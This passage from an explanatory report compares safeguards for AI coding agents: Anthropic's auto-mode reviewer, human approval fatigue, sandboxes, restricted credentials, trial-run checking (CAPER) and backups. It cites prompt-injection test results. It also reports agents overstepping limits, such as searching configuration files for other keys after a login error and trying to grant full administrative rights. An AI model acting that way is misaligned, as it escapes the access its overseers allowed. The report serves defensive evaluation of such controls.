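The two sources also disagree about what a vague request permits. Ji and colleagues treat the remark that a job "could use attention" as permission for the agent to cancel it, so they count stopping the cancellation as a false alarm. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the user hasn't clearly asked for is unauthorised, so some of the 22 false alarms may be correct stops.

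One type of task, removing stored files, accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Without it, the miss rate would be 64% (37 of 58). The labels are reasonably reliable, since a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues say that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because theirs comes from a stress test.

Their more practical result is that the agent completed 29.7% of requests without touching a forbidden target when all checks were off, and 32.8% with auto mode. The reviewer made little difference because it blocked some permitted actions as well as some forbidden ones. Both evaluations tested early versions that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed the model and the rules.

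Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests, which focus on attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the project. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

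Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. This isn't strong evidence that the reviewer helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models without it.

The same test gives clearer evidence that a reviewer helps in a competing product, OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts without approval checks and in 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, which seems reasonable because Anthropic paid for the test and its own models did better.

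### How carefully people approve

A reviewing model might still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research company, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. At some point in each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved.

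The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked it 937 times (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them stopped it, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person after the reviewer would have helped very little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, which would have brought the total stopped to 943, or 89.6%. If their errors had been independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16. A host therefore can't multiply two reviewers' miss rates to get their combined miss rate, because both may well miss the same commands.

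The testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits habituation, in which people stop reading prompts after approving many harmless ones. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Asking less often wouldn't be enough in any case, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

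In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because if only 1% of actions were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, but they may do so as a matter of taste. A better sign of fatigue is that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts.

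The comparison calls for caution. Anthropic published it in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, so the company had an interest in the result. The testers had no data of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a live system. The post doesn't list the dangerous commands. It also doesn't give a false-positive rate for either side, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the cases that cause accidents often look routine.

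Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they may choose manual approval for riskier work. The figures also exclude sessions that weren't flagged, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

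An independent test would need researchers with no stake in the product and dangerous commands that Anthropic hadn't chosen, including deletions with a plausible but wrong target. The researchers should also include harmless commands to measure false alarms, and randomly assign participants to see few or many prompts before the dangerous one. Ideally, the participants would be developers working on copies of their own projects and rewarded for keeping the data intact.

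Approval prompts can still help. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 23 tasks containing planted misleading material. Attacks succeeded in 29.2% of trials when the agents had to ask for approval and in 95.6% when they could approve their own actions. However, the agents completed fewer tasks when they had to ask. The trials presumably ran without people, so they measure the benefit of holding an action back, not how well a person would judge it.

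Some developers check by hand only the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that an engineer at the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. Anthropic selected this customer for its own blog, but it also recommends manual checks for high-stakes changes. Someone who reviews ten calls a week probably reads them more carefully than someone who reviews a hundred a day, although no test described here has measured that.

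### Limiting what an action can reach

The remaining measures depend less on predicting which actions are dangerous, and each covers a different kind of error.

| Measure | Error it covers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A misjudged action that reaches for files or machines outside a boundary | Damage inside the boundary, and data sent to permitted addresses |
| Restricted credentials | A deletion with the wrong target, or one that a script hides | Mistakes within the rights that the task needs |
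| Trial run | Effects that the command's text doesn't show | Effects on outside services, and effects that come later |
| Backups and undo | Destruction that someone notices in time | Leaked secrets, sent messages and payments |

A sandbox is an environment that the operating system or a container isolates from the rest of the machine. Its limits apply to a command and to everything the command starts, directly or through other scripts. If the sandbox has no network access, `npm test` can't reach the customers' database on another server, whatever the test script contains.

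In Zhu and colleagues' trials, cutting off the network reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 57.1% to 0.8%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by 24.5 percentage points, since many tasks need the network. A read-only mode reduced successful attacks from 8.3% to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed by 34 percentage points. Lists of forbidden commands had a smaller effect on attacks and didn't reduce the number of tasks completed.

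Opening the sandbox to particular addresses would recover some of the lost work. Claude Code does this for one command at a time. The agent lists the addresses that the command needs, and the reviewer approves or rejects the list together with the command. But the reviewer must then judge correctly again, because an attacker may be able to read data sent to an approved address.

A sandbox that includes the project can't protect the project from the agent, which can still replace a finished source file with a placeholder. The sandbox's boundary can also fail. Zhu and colleagues mention that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported failures of network isolation during security evaluations.

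With restricted credentials, the service that receives the request enforces the limit instead. A hidden deletion like the one in the earlier test-script example does no harm if the agent's account isn't allowed to delete live data, so the host doesn't need to recognise it.

The restriction has to match the task, which is difficult when the task is dangerous. An account for cleaning up old orders needs the right to delete orders, so it can also delete the wrong ones. A database may be able to limit the account to orders above a certain age, but someone has to set that up in advance.

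An account with few permissions also gives little protection if the agent can find one with more. Anthropic describes an agent that got a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. An agent that shouldn't have administrative rights shouldn't be able to grant them. In another case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control, but auto mode stopped it.

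### Trying the action first

A trial run shows what an action would change before it changes anything. For example, `terraform plan` compares the configuration files with the recorded infrastructure and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. The list shows the target and extent of the change, which the destructive flag leaves out. A plan for the final command in the DataTalks.Club accident would have shown the production database among the items to delete.

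Such a plan is reliable only if the information behind it is complete, and the state file was at first missing from Grigorev's new computer. The plan also covers only resources that Terraform manages directly, so it probably wouldn't have listed the automated backups. Somebody still has to read the plan, and a person who approves commands without reading them may also approve a plan unread.

Most shell commands have no plan option. CAPER, the checker presented in *Shall We Approve?*, gets a similar list by running the command for real in a container that it can restore:

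1. CAPER saves a snapshot of the container, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
3. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes, with changed files, attempted connections and any secrets that the command read.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

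The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| What decides | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | none |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode, with another company's model as reviewer | 62.7% | 3.9% |
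| A model that reads the conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The model that read only the conversation and command prevented much of the harm, but it also stopped most of the safe twins. Predicting the effects made it safer but did not reduce the false alarms. It could separate the dangerous tasks from the safe ones only when it saw the observed effects, which suggests that reviewers mainly lack information rather than strictness.

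The researchers built this test themselves around hidden damage, which a trial run is best at finding. On another benchmark, whose 682 tasks are more varied, CAPER reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, compared with 15.0% for CARE. The share that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often refused a task or stopped to ask. CAPER took about 3.2 seconds to review a command, while CARE's static rules take less than a thousandth of a second.

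A trial run can't show what an outside service would do. If a command sends a payment request, CAPER blocks the network and reports the attempted connection, so the model has to decide without evidence of whether the payment would have gone through. Letting the request out would show the result, but any payment would be real, and restoring the container wouldn't reverse it. Some services offer a test mode or a preview, which solves the problem only for those services.

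Delayed damage is also hard to detect with a trial run. In the earlier server-log example, the trial run would show only the changed number in the configuration file, so the model would have to infer that a deletion will follow. A program may also behave differently the next time it runs, because the date, the input or the environment has changed. The researchers list this as a limitation, and they didn't test attackers who adapt to the checker.

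### Backups and undo

Backups work even when every check has failed, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the action as dangerous. However, they protect against the agent only if its account can't delete them, which wasn't true of the automated backups at DataTalks.Club.

Version control, which stores earlier versions of a project's files, protects a coding agent's everyday work in the same way. Anthropic relies on it to justify letting routine edits inside the project run without review. But version control can restore only what someone has saved to it. If a developer works all morning without saving a version and an agent then discards the changes, that work is lost.

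Someone also has to notice the damage, and the agent can't be relied on to do so. *Shall We Approve?* tests YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 tasks with hidden damage. In 33 of the other 36, the damage remained at the end. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 7.8% with CAPER, which decides before it keeps the changes.

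On the more varied tasks, YoloFS had a harm rate of 21.2%, slightly higher than the 19.7% without any approval. Some of those tasks involved secrets, and restoring a file doesn't retrieve a password that the agent has already sent out. The owner can disable a leaked password or key by replacing it, but can't do the same for a leaked medical record.
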